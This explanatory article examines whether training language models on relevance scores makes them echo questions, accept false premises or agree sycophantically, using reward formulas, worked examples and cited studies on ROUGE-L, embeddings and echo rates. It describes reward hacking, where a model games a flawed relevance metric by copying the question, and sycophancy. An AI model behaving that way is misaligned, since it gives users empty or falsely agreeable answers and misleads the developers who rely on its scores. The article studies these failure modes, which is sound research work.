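# Does rewarding on-topic answers teach language models to echo the question and agree with the asker?

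## Relevance, repetition and agreement: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers train such models further to turn them into chatbots, which requires a way to grade replies. They often grade replies for relevance, which is whether the reply addresses the question. A *relevance score* is any number meant to measure this, whether or not the reply is true. Developers use these scores to compare chatbots and filter out off-topic answers. Some also use them in training, so that the model learns to write replies that score well.

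A sentence that repeats the question is plainly about the question, so it may get a high relevance score. A model trained on such scores could then learn to repeat questions back to people. It could conceivably also adopt the asker's framing, accept the question's assumptions, or agree with the asker's opinions. These are separate behaviours, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

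### How a score shapes a model

A language model gives every possible reply to a question some probability and draws one, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The *base policy* is the model before this training. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts and receives a number, the *reward*, which training tries to raise by changing the policy. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes answering a question as a single step of this kind, in which the policy writes a reply, a scorer grades it, and training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward.

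Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a prompt with four sampled replies whose rewards are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.425. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts that mean from each reward, leaving +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225. The version that *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes then divides each result by the spread of the group's rewards. Replies with positive numbers become more likely and replies with negative numbers become less likely. The model gets no information about which part of the best reply earned the 0.7, so if that reply happened to open by restating the question, restating becomes a little more likely along with everything else in it.

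A developer can also select among a model's replies without changing the model. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N replies, a scorer grades them, and the user sees only the one with the highest grade. Rejection sampling instead trains the model on the highest-graded replies. Lambert reports that successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more replies per prompt.

For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. For open-ended questions developers often use a *reward model*, which is a model trained on people's choices between replies to predict which they would prefer. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

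$$P(\text{people prefer } y \text{ to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Here r(y) is the reward of reply y. When two replies have equal rewards, people choose each equally often, and when the rewards differ by 1, about 73% of people prefer the one with the higher reward. A reward model of this sort predicts what people like rather than measuring relevance, and people may like a reply because it is on topic or because it flatters them.

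*Optimisation pressure* is how hard training or selection pushes towards high-reward replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, identify a setting that controls it in each method. The setting is N in best-of-N and, in reinforcement learning, the weight of the reward relative to a penalty for straying from the base policy. They also prove conditions under which more pressure makes an unwanted behaviour more common, roughly when that behaviour is over-represented among the replies with the highest rewards.

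### Why developers reward relevance

Relevance rewards keep a model from scoring well with true but off-topic facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) wanted to train a model to make fewer false statements. Rewarding only the share of correct claims favours short replies, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty. If the number of correct claims is rewarded too, the model can raise its score with facts that don't concern the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

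Their remedy was a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot J$$

F is the number of claims that pass an automatic fact check, and T is the total number of claims in the reply. J is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the reply to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight given to detail, and μ is the weight given to the judge's verdict. A page of accurate immigration law scores well on the first two terms, and only J can lower its score for not addressing the question. But J reflects both relevance and general quality, so it would be hard to attribute a change in the model's behaviour under this reward to relevance alone.

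### What relevance scores compare

Many relevance scores rest on *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text's meaning. *HAMMER* (2025) gives one way to make it: run the sentence through a language model, which produces a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and average the lists. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings a and b then says how alike the texts are:

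$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the result. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but with lists of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have 0. The formula does not measure whether a text is true.

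The most direct use of embeddings is to compare the reply with the question. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner*, a filter for chatbot output, embeds both, computes their cosine similarity and checks it against a threshold. In the company's example, a user asks what mitochondria do, the model replies that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the filter rejects the reply.

Other scores compare the reply with a *reference answer* written by a person. *RUBER* (2017), an early method for grading open-ended conversation, used both kinds of score. One scorer measured how similar a reply was to the reference, and a second, a small neural network, measured how closely the reply related to the user's message. The second was needed because a single reference cannot cover every topic a good reply might take up.

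Training rewards can also compare a reply with a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a reward of zero when the cosine s between the two is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when it is above. If τ were 0.6, a reply with a cosine of 0.7 would get 0.25 and one with 0.9 would get 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the question, so repeating the question helps only to the extent that the reference answer resembles it.

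A less direct method tries to recover the question from the reply. In Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a metric for testing question-answering systems, a language model reads the reply and writes three questions it might be answering. The score is the average cosine similarity between those questions and the real one. Suppose someone asks where France is and what its capital is, and the reply says only that France is in western Europe. The recovered questions will all be about location, which lowers the score. Ragas states that the metric does not evaluate factual accuracy. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) turns the idea into a reward model and tests seven ways of comparing the recovered instruction with the original, from counting shared words to having a large language model judge the match.

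Finally, a developer can ask a trained judge, usually another language model, for a verdict. The judge's instructions then define relevance, and the definitions vary:

- Microsoft's *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*, a file of program code with such instructions, defines relevance as "how effectively a response addresses a question" and includes accuracy and completeness in it.
- MLflow's *Answer and Context Relevance Judges* ask whether a reply addresses the user's input without wandering into unrelated topics.
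- *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) belongs to a line of work in which a model grades its own replies for training. Its judge awards up to five points, the fourth for addressing the question directly and comprehensively and the fifth for a reply tailored to the question "without extraneous information".

A judge that strictly followed the five-point scale would not give the fifth point to a reply padded with the user's own words. Finding out whether real judges do this requires experiments.

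### One question and four replies

The question "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" assumes something false. Time's *Did Einstein flunk math?* reports that in 1935 a rabbi in Princeton showed Einstein a newspaper column making this claim, and he answered, "I never failed in mathematics." His leaving grades from his Swiss school, which appear in the Einstein Papers' *Final Grades, Aargau Kantonsschule*, include 6s in algebra and geometry, and the Papers' editors note that 6 was the highest mark. He did fail to get into the Zurich polytechnic at his first attempt. According to the Einstein Papers' *ETH Entrance Examination*, this was apparently because of the general part of the exam, which covered subjects such as literature and history, and he must have done well in the scientific part.

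Here are four possible replies:

- Reply A: "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?"
- Reply B: "Einstein failed mathematics at school because the lessons bored him."
- Reply C: "Einstein did not fail mathematics at school; he excelled at it."
- Reply D: "That story is a myth; his marks were excellent."

Einstein's grades in Munich were high, but *9 Things You May Not Know About Albert Einstein* (Andrews, 2015) reports that he did resent what he called the "mechanical discipline" of his teachers there. Reply B is the tempting one because this makes its reason sound right.

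| Reply | Words of the question it repeats (out of 7) | What it does with the premise | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Repeats it without answering | Makes no statement |
| B | 4, or 5 if "failed" counts as "fail" | Accepts it | No |
| C | 6 | Rejects it | Yes |
| D | 0 | Rejects it | Yes |

### Telling the behaviours apart

*Restatement* is repeating or paraphrasing the question inside the reply, usefully or not. It is often polite. The sample reply in the MLflow documentation, "The capital of France is Paris," restates the question and answers it in a full sentence. Reply C restates nearly all of the Einstein question to deny its premise. An *echo* is a restatement that adds nothing to the answer, and a copy is a word-for-word echo. Reply A is a copy. It gives no reason for the supposed failure and endorses no opinion.

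*Premise acceptance* means answering as if the question's assumptions were true. Reply B does this while restating much of the question, but a reply can easily do one without the other. For example, "The lessons bored him" accepts the same false premise and shares no word with the question.

*Mirroring* is adopting the asker's wording, tone or framing of the question. If someone types "lol why did einstein flunk maths" and the model answers "lol he didn't, he was great at it", the model has mirrored the asker's tone while correcting the mistake.

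*Agreement* is endorsing a view that the asker has stated or implied. It usually occurs with premise acceptance, because people tend to believe what their questions assume, but either can occur without the other. A pupil might write, "My worksheet asks why Einstein failed mathematics, but I don't think he did. What should I put?" A model that answers that Einstein was bored has accepted the worksheet's premise and disagreed with the pupil. Someone else might say that school tests measure talent badly and then ask why Einstein failed mathematics. A model could agree about the tests and still point out that Einstein didn't fail.

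*Sycophancy* is agreement, praise or deference that the facts or good judgement do not support. Telling the doubtful pupil "You're right, he didn't fail" is not sycophantic, because the pupil is right. Calling the Einstein question brilliant and then correcting it is sycophantic even though the answer disagrees with the asker, because the praise is undeserved.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Shapira and colleagues count any endorsement of a false stance as sycophancy, whether the user states the stance outright or only implies it by how they frame a question. They include accepting a flawed premise, so Reply B is sycophantic by their definition. This definition is reasonable for measuring harm, but it combines premise acceptance with agreement, so a study that uses it cannot show which of the two a training reward has changed.

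### Three claims to test

The suspicion that rewarding relevance makes models echo the question and agree with the asker rests on three linked claims. The first is that repeating the question raises an answer's relevance score. The second is that training on this score therefore makes the model repeat more. The third is that the model then goes beyond repeating the asker's words and also adopts their framing, premises and views.

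Researchers can test the claim about the score without training a model. They can take the *copy baseline*, the score a relevance measure gives to a reply that only repeats the question, such as Reply A. If that score is close to or above a good answer's, the measure has a flaw that training could exploit. Most models in training already give answers, so it also matters whether the measure scores "The capital of France is Paris" higher than plain "Paris".

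A relevance score that rewards repeating the question may still not teach a model to do it. Methods such as GRPO and best-of-N can only favour replies that the model already produces sometimes, so they can't reward repetition that never appears in the samples. Another term in the reward may also outweigh the gain from repeating, or the optimisation pressure may be too weak. And if a model does repeat questions after training, it may have learned to do so from people who like full sentences. A fair test therefore compares the model with another whose training differed only in the relevance score.

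The link between repeating an asker's words and agreeing with their views is the hardest to establish. Reply C contradicts the question but repeats more of it than Reply B does, so a score that only counted shared words would favour C's correction over B's error. For repetition to lead a model to accept false premises, the score must prefer B to C for some other reason, or the model must generalise from copying words to deferring to people. Shapira and colleagues instead trace agreement to people's preference for replies that affirm their views, which reward models learn from their choices. A model that both echoes and agrees could therefore have learned the two behaviours from different sources.

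## When training on a score makes a side behaviour grow

How much training on a relevance score increases echoing depends on how strongly the score favours echoes, how strongly training optimises for the score, and how often the model echoed the question before training. Shapira and colleagues proved a formula relating these quantities. They derived it to study agreement with false beliefs, tested its predictions with reward models, and used it to design a penalty. The proof applies to any behaviour that can be described by a number, so it also covers echoing.

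### The reweighting formula

Let x be a prompt and y a reply. The base policy gives the reply a probability π_base(y|x), and the scorer gives it a reward r(x,y). The behaviour of interest is g(x,y), which could be 1 for an echo and 0 for anything else, or the fraction of the question's words that the reply repeats. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{base})$$

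E_π is an average over replies drawn from the policy π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from the base policy. It is the average, over replies from π, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under π divided by its probability under the base policy. β is the optimisation pressure, and a larger β reduces the penalty for drifting.

The policy that solves this problem exactly is

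$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{base}(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_{base}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

Each reply keeps its old probability multiplied by a weight, e^{βr}, which grows with its reward. Z is the average weight, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new average of g is therefore the old average with these weights included:

$$E_{\beta}[g] = \frac{E_{base}\left[g\, e^{\beta r}\right]}{Z}$$

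Subtracting the old average, E_base[g], gives the change:

$$E_{\beta}[g] - E_{base}[g] = \frac{E_{base}\left[g\, e^{\beta r}\right] - E_{base}[g]\, E_{base}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{base}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. So for a given prompt, a behaviour grows exactly when the base policy's replies that show more of it tend to have higher weights. Averaging these changes over prompts gives the overall change.

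When β is small, e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β times the covariance of g with the reward r.

### Echo with numbers

For a yes-or-no behaviour such as echo, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of echoes under the base policy, m₁ the average weight of an echo, and m₀ the average weight of any other reply. Then

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

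The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when half the replies are echoes, 0.09 when a tenth are, and about 0.001 when one in a thousand is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every echo scores 0.9, every other reply scores 0.6, and the pressure is 10. An echo's weight is then e⁹, about 8,103, and any other reply's is e⁶, about 403. If the model echoed 10% of the time before training, Z is about 1,173 and the share rises by 59 percentage points, to about 69%. If it echoed 0.1% of the time, Z is about 411 and the share rises only to about 2%. A score that favours echo therefore has a much larger effect when the model already echoes often than when it almost never does.

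The penalty for drifting explains the difference. A policy that only echoed would have a divergence of ln(1/p) from the base policy, which is 2.3 for the first model and 6.9 for the second. At a pressure of 10, this reduces the reward by 0.23 and 0.69 respectively. Echoing every time would raise the first model's average reward by 0.27, which is more than its penalty, but would raise the second model's by only 0.30, which is well below its penalty. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning, makes the same point about shortcuts in general. It explains that the penalty applies to replies that are unlikely under the reference policy, and not to the loss of other good replies. A model can therefore collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the reference policy already uses it.

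Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the formula. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other N−1 draws must all score no higher, which has probability U(y)^{N−1}. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the reply's probability by N·U(y)^{N−1}, and

$$\text{change in } E[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{base}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

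The proof assumes that no two replies tie for the top score. All echoes tie in the example, so the example needs a rule that breaks ties at random. An echo then wins whenever the draws include at least one echo, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. With 16 draws, an echo share of 10% becomes about 81%, and a share of 0.1% becomes about 1.6%. Since U is never above 1, best-of-N can multiply a behaviour's share by at most N.

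| Echo share before | Pressure 1 | Pressure 10 | Pressure 20 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 2.0% | 29% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 17% | 80% | 15% |
| 10% | 13% | 69% | 98% | 81% |

For a behaviour with a starting share of 10%, the weak-pressure rule predicts a rise of 2.7 points at a pressure of 1, close to the true rise of 3.0. At a pressure of 10, it predicts 27 points, but the true rise is 59. Even a rare behaviour can become common under enough pressure. One that starts at 0.1% reaches 29% when the pressure doubles from 10 to 20. A pressure value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the score, because pressure affects the result only through its product with the score gap.

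Average scores can be misleading at high pressure. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a behaviour grows under weak pressure and shrinks under strong pressure, and a small change to the echo example produces the same pattern. Suppose 1% of the other replies are excellent answers that score 1.0, while the rest still score 0.6. An echo share of 10% then rises to about 59% at a pressure of 10, but falls to about 3% at a pressure of 60, where the excellent answers make up nearly all the replies.

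### Growth without direct payment

Training can make a model restate the question more often even if restating does not itself raise the score, as long as it tends to accompany something that does, such as completeness.

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance rule in real training runs. They took six copies of a small language model partway through training, switched each to altered reward models that valued formatting more or less, and trained for 200 more steps. To make their forecasts before these runs, they sampled 16 replies to each of 200 prompts and calculated how each feature varied with the change in reward. Twenty forecasts had the same sign for all six copies, and all 20 got the direction right. The forecasts also explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and reply length. As their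 plan required, they left out two altered reward models under which reply length grew out of control.

A more obvious method is to delete a feature from a reply and see how far the score drops. Forecasts based on deletion explained only 50% of the change overall and 7% of the change in length, against 84% for the covariance. Length grew partly because the longer replies that carried formatting also got higher rewards. Echo was not among the features tested, but if restatement works the same way, cutting the restated question out of a reply and scoring it again would show how much restatement adds to the score, yet could still miss much of its growth during training.

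Copying can also increase under a reward unrelated to relevance. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on maths problems with solutions written as code, which typically included a comment copying the question. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model's outputs increasingly followed the conventions of its original training data, and the copied question was one of the conventions the researchers tracked.

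### How often models echo unprompted

The formula needs the echo share before training. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, measured how often small chatbots copy a prompt when nobody has asked them to. They built three sets of prompts:

- Set A has 384 passages that six models wrote themselves, such as explanations, code and problem statements. The researchers kept a passage if the model that wrote it, given the passage as a prompt, copied a continuous stretch of at least 40% of it in one of ten tries.
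- Set B has 384 prompts from a loop in which each answer became the next prompt, for ten rounds. Many are statements typical of a helpful assistant, with no request in them.
- Set C has 128 passages that did not produce an echo in the same kind of screening.

The researchers used a stricter test for the measurements. A reply counted as a full echo if it began with the whole prompt, and as a partial echo if it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens before diverging. They ran the test at several settings of *temperature*, which controls randomness. At 1.0 the model draws each token according to its own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. The table combines full and partial echoes.

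| Model | Set A, temp. 1.0 | Set A, temp. 0 | Set B, temp. 1.0 | Set B, temp. 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.13% | 3.65% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.03% | 2.34% | 8.95% | 9.11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.94% | 0.26% | 0.27% | 1.56% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.38% | 1.04% | 0.29% | 1.56% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.63% | 5.73% | 2.27% | 12.50% |

A compressed version of SmolLM2 reached 15.36% on Set B at temperature 0. Copying rates were higher at low temperatures in most cases, so for some prompts copying is the model's most likely output.

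These figures span almost the whole range of the worked example, from about one reply in 10,000 to about one in ten. But Okulska and colleagues warn that they measured echo on diagnostic prompts and did not estimate how common it is in deployment. They picked Set A because its prompts cause echoes, and few users send a chatbot statements like those in Set B, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. The test also does not count paraphrases or copying that starts later in the reply.

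Measured rates of echoing are much higher when the definition includes restating the question in any words. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before a final answer. A detector trained to spot traces that open with such a restatement found it in 71–86% of traces from three open models on school maths problems. Some of this restatement is useful. Inserting a restatement into failed traces raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points for two reasoning models. A score based only on the final answer would not reward the trace directly, but the gap between the two studies suggests that training has far more ordinary restatement than word-for-word copying to reinforce.

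### How an echo sustains itself

Language models can copy a long prompt word for word, choosing the right token dozens of times in a row, because they have components that make each further step easy. An *attention head* is a part of the network that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a type called an *induction head*, which continues repeated sequences. It finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and makes the token that followed it more likely now. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat on the mat" more likely. It works on any sequence, including random tokens, so a model can copy a question it has never seen. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 such heads in standard models with 1.7 billion parameters.

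If a reply to the Einstein question starts with "Why did Einstein", these heads will make "fail" more likely as the next word, then "mathematics", and so on to the end of the question. The opening therefore matters most. Okulska and colleagues tested this by forcing replies to begin with the first few tokens of a prompt from Set C, the prompts that had not caused echoes. Gemma went on to echo in 16.1% of replies after two forced tokens and 39.9% after five. Qwen, which almost never echoed by itself, did so in 39.8% of replies after five forced tokens. OLMo-2 1B reached only 7.7%.

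The researchers then switched off the attention heads that scored highest on a test for induction. Without the top 16, Gemma's echo rate across Sets A and B fell from 4.97% to zero and SmolLM2's from 1.97% to 0.04%. Switching off 16 random heads left the rates at 4.65% and 1.47%. Memorised training text seems to play a smaller part. For OLMo-2, the first five words appeared in public training data for 33% of the prompts that caused echoes and 9% of those that did not. The gap was smaller for SmolLM2, at 26% and 18%.

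These experiments involved no reward training, but they suggest that models can already copy the question. A reward for echo would then only need to make them more likely to begin an answer with the question's first few words.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the best policy for a fixed reward, and real training may not reach it. In separate, longer runs, Wang and colleagues found that the response to a change in reward levelled off at about half the size the theory implies. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the drift penalty, as usually implemented in GRPO, gives biased updates, so training does not optimise the intended objective. Zhao and colleagues also saw a run in which the less accurate of two answer formats took over, although only accuracy was rewarded and the formula would normally predict the reverse.

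The covariance can also change during training. Wang and colleagues recalculated it after 400 steps, following a cut in the reward for formatting, and found that it had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. The reward isn't fixed either if a model grades its own replies or developers retrain the reward model during training.

Rare behaviours are the hardest to predict. In the formula, any behaviour with a higher reward grows, however rare it is, but in real training a model learns only from the replies it samples. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small models on a puzzle where the usual tool sometimes stops working and the model should switch to another. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions in the original training data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned it. When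 it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and the switch became even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch they had missed before. A run usually learned it for all nine rules in the puzzle or for none.

Echo could behave the same way, staying negligible in one run and spreading to every kind of question in another. If 0.1% of replies are echoes, only about 1 in 125 groups of eight will contain one, but a long run samples many thousands of groups. Developers of long runs may also reset the reference policy to the current best model, as *ARMOR* does in its experiments. Three rounds at a pressure of 10, with a reset after each, add up to a pressure of 30 relative to the original model. In the worked example, that raises the echo share from 0.1% to 89%.

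A quick check before training may also miss the behaviour. A model that echoes 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing no echoes in 300 samples. At a pressure of 10, its echo rate rises to 17%.

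## Similarity scores: shared words and nearby embeddings

The echo example used invented scores. Real scores that compare two texts directly include some that count shared words and others that compare embeddings. Arithmetic partly shows how an echo would score on these measures, and experiments with chatbots show more.

### Counting the question's words

The simplest score is recall, the share of the question's words that appear in the reply. Scoring programs often reduce words to their stems first, so "failed" counts as "fail". With stemming, the copy of the Einstein question (Reply A) scores 7/7, the false answer (B) scores 5/7, and the two corrections (C and D) score 6/7 and 0/7.

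A reply that copies the question gets a perfect recall score, and a real answer scores higher if it restates the question. For "What is the capital of France?", the reply "The capital of France is Paris" scores 5/6, while "Paris" alone scores 0. Among the Einstein replies, C scores higher than B only because it contains the word "did".

A more widely used score, ROUGE-L, also takes word order into account. It finds the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has L words and the texts have m and n words, a common form of the score is

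$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The denominator lowers the score of a long reply in which few words match. B has ten words and shares "Einstein fail mathematics at school" with the question in the same order, so it scores 10/17, or 0.59. C has eleven words, including both "did" and "Einstein", but these are in the opposite order from the question, so only one of them can count and L is again 5. C scores 10/18, or 0.56, slightly behind B. Neither score measures whether a reply accepts the premise. A small change in the formula reverses the order of the true and false answers.

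### Why references still reward an echo

Developers usually compute ROUGE-L against a reference answer. People who write full-sentence answers tend to reuse the question's words, so this is less safe than it looks, even though the reference contains information that the question lacks. The table gives each reply's scores when the reference is "Einstein did not fail mathematics at school; he was always good at it."

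| Reply | Recall of the question's words | ROUGE-L against the question | ROUGE-L against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 7/7 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B (false answer) | 5/7 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| C (correction in the question's words) | 6/7 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| D (correction in other words) | 0/7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Scoring against the reference correctly ranks C first. But the copy still gets 0.50 without answering anything, and it scores higher than both the false answer and Reply D, which is a good answer. If the reference had used D's wording instead, the copy would have scored zero. So the reward for echoing depends on how the reference writers happened to phrase their answers.

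### A copied question on a public benchmark

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested copying on a real benchmark. Its questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), where people answer in paragraphs. Each question had about 12 human answers on average, and a system's score was based on its best match with any of them.

One of the researchers' test entries was the question copied five times, because longer outputs tend to get higher ROUGE-L scores on this benchmark. Repetition can lower the score when the reference is short. A second copy of the Einstein question would reduce its score against the 13-word reference from 0.50 to 0.44. But a single copy is too short to match much of a paragraph-length reference.

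The table gives their ROUGE-L results, multiplied by 100. RAG and BART + DPR were real systems that looked up documents and wrote answers from them. The benchmark's organisers kept the human answers to the test questions hidden, so the test set has no human scores.

| Answer | Validation questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
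| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 | 23.2 |

On the validation questions, the copy beat both earlier systems and came within about a point of the longest human answer. On the test questions, it beat only RAG. Under a second score, which counted shared words in any order, it lost to both systems on the validation questions. A random answer to a different question did about as well as RAG, so part of the problem was that ROUGE-L hardly distinguished good paragraphs from bad ones.

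The researchers' own system scored higher on ROUGE-L than the longest human answer, but they suspected this was misleading. They showed people a question with both answers in random order. People preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time; the rest were ties. Annotators said afterwards that both answers were often fluent but that one eventually drifted off topic. This comparison did not include the copied question, but it shows that ROUGE-L could rank two real answers in the opposite order from people.

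In the same study, about 13% of the nouns, names and numbers in the system's answers came from the question, compared with 8% in human answers. The researchers had trained the system to predict the words of human answers, not rewarded it for ROUGE-L. A model can therefore reuse more of the question than people do even when it is not rewarded for relevance.

### Training on shared words

These systems are old, but ROUGE-L has not changed, and researchers still use it as a reward. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* reports one such experiment, whose training questions included some from ELI5. The researchers trained copies of two small language models with GRPO, using a different reward for each copy. One reward was ROUGE-L, and another was BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference by matching the embeddings of their tokens.

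For the larger model, which had three billion parameters, GPT-4's ratings and human ratings moved in opposite directions. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 5, and its average fell from 3.59 before training to 3.37 with ROUGE-L and 3.49 with BERTScore. Four of the researchers rated a smaller sample without knowing which model had written each answer, and their average rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.31 with ROUGE-L and 3.23 with BERTScore. GPT-4's ratings of the smaller model clearly fell. On ELI5 questions, the share of its answers rated 4 or higher dropped from 49% to 6% with ROUGE-L and 1% with BERTScore.

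The researchers describe the larger model's answers after this training as generic and sometimes repetitive. Asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, it tended to define each term instead. Such a reply reuses the prompt's words without doing the task, though it is not strictly an echo. The share of repeated word pairs within a reply also rose under ROUGE-L, from 4.7% to 8.6%, but this does not show whether the model had started to repeat the question. ROUGE-L itself rose by only 0.05 during training, so neither copying nor anything else had raised the model's reward by much.

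Rewards based on shared words can also work well. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many of a reply's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. Models trained with BLEU followed instructions about as well as models trained with a reward model. On creative tasks, the BLEU model scored 66.7, the one trained with a reward model scored 67.2, and one trained to imitate the references scored 60.4. References from the strong models Claude and o4-mini gave the best results.

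The quality of the references may explain some of the difference between these two studies, since the ELI5 references are casual Reddit posts. The references would also affect whether a policy learns to echo the question, because restating it raises the score if the references open that way and lowers the score if they go straight to the answer.

In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025), researchers trained a model to answer spoken questions, using several word-based rewards in turn. Each reward produced the best results on its own score, but usually worse results on the others. A rise in the score used for training is therefore weak evidence that answers have improved, and a developer who tracks only that score could miss that the model is restating the question more often.

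### Embeddings and the echoing problem

If a metric embeds the question and the reply with the same model and compares the embeddings directly, a reply that copies the question gets a cosine similarity of 1, because the two embeddings are identical. That is the maximum, so no answer can score higher. Protect AI's filter for off-topic replies works this way, so a reply that only repeated the question would pass it at any threshold.

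A similar calculation suggests that restating the question would raise the score of a real answer. Suppose the question and the answer have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of c. Suppose also that the embedding of a reply containing both is the average of the two. Its cosine with the question is then

$$\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

This is greater than c whenever c is below 1. Even an answer with a cosine of 0 would reach about 0.71 if it first restated the question. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a real model's numbers for each word depend on the surrounding words, and the combined embedding is not an exact average.

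Some systems use one network for the user's message and another for the reply. A copied message then has no automatic advantage, since the two networks can give the same words different embeddings. Training can still create that advantage. Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017) found this while working on the chatbot Replika, and described it in *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*. Their system chose the reply from a fixed list whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to that of the user's message. For "What is the purpose of living?", it might choose "What is the purpose of existence?" The researchers called this the *echoing problem*.

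They traced it to how the two networks had learned. The networks were trained on 79 million tweets with their replies. For each tweet, training pushed the real reply's score above that of a randomly chosen wrong reply. Real replies usually mention the same things as the tweet, and random ones almost never do, so the networks could rank them correctly just by matching topics. A message matches its own topic better than any other text does, and it never appeared among the wrong replies.

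To measure the problem, the researchers took 509 new messages and, for each one, ranked every reply and every message in the test set as a possible answer. On average, the message itself ranked 0.9 among the answers, where 0 is first place. The researchers then tried two repairs that used *hard negatives*, which are wrong replies that the model scores nearly as high as the right one.

- In the first repair, the wrong replies came only from other people's replies. This made echoing slightly worse, with an average rank of 0.49.
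- In the second, the wrong replies could also include the user's own message. The average rank of the echoed message fell to 19.43. These messages made up as much as half of the wrong replies in a batch of training data.

The second repair also raised the share of messages for which the right reply was among the top two candidates, from 18% to 29%. Deleting exact copies from the original model's list raised it to 26%, but deletion doesn't catch paraphrases. After the first repair, the model's top three answers to "What is the purpose of dying?" were the question itself and two versions that replaced "dying" with "living" and "existence". After the second, its top answer was "To have a life."

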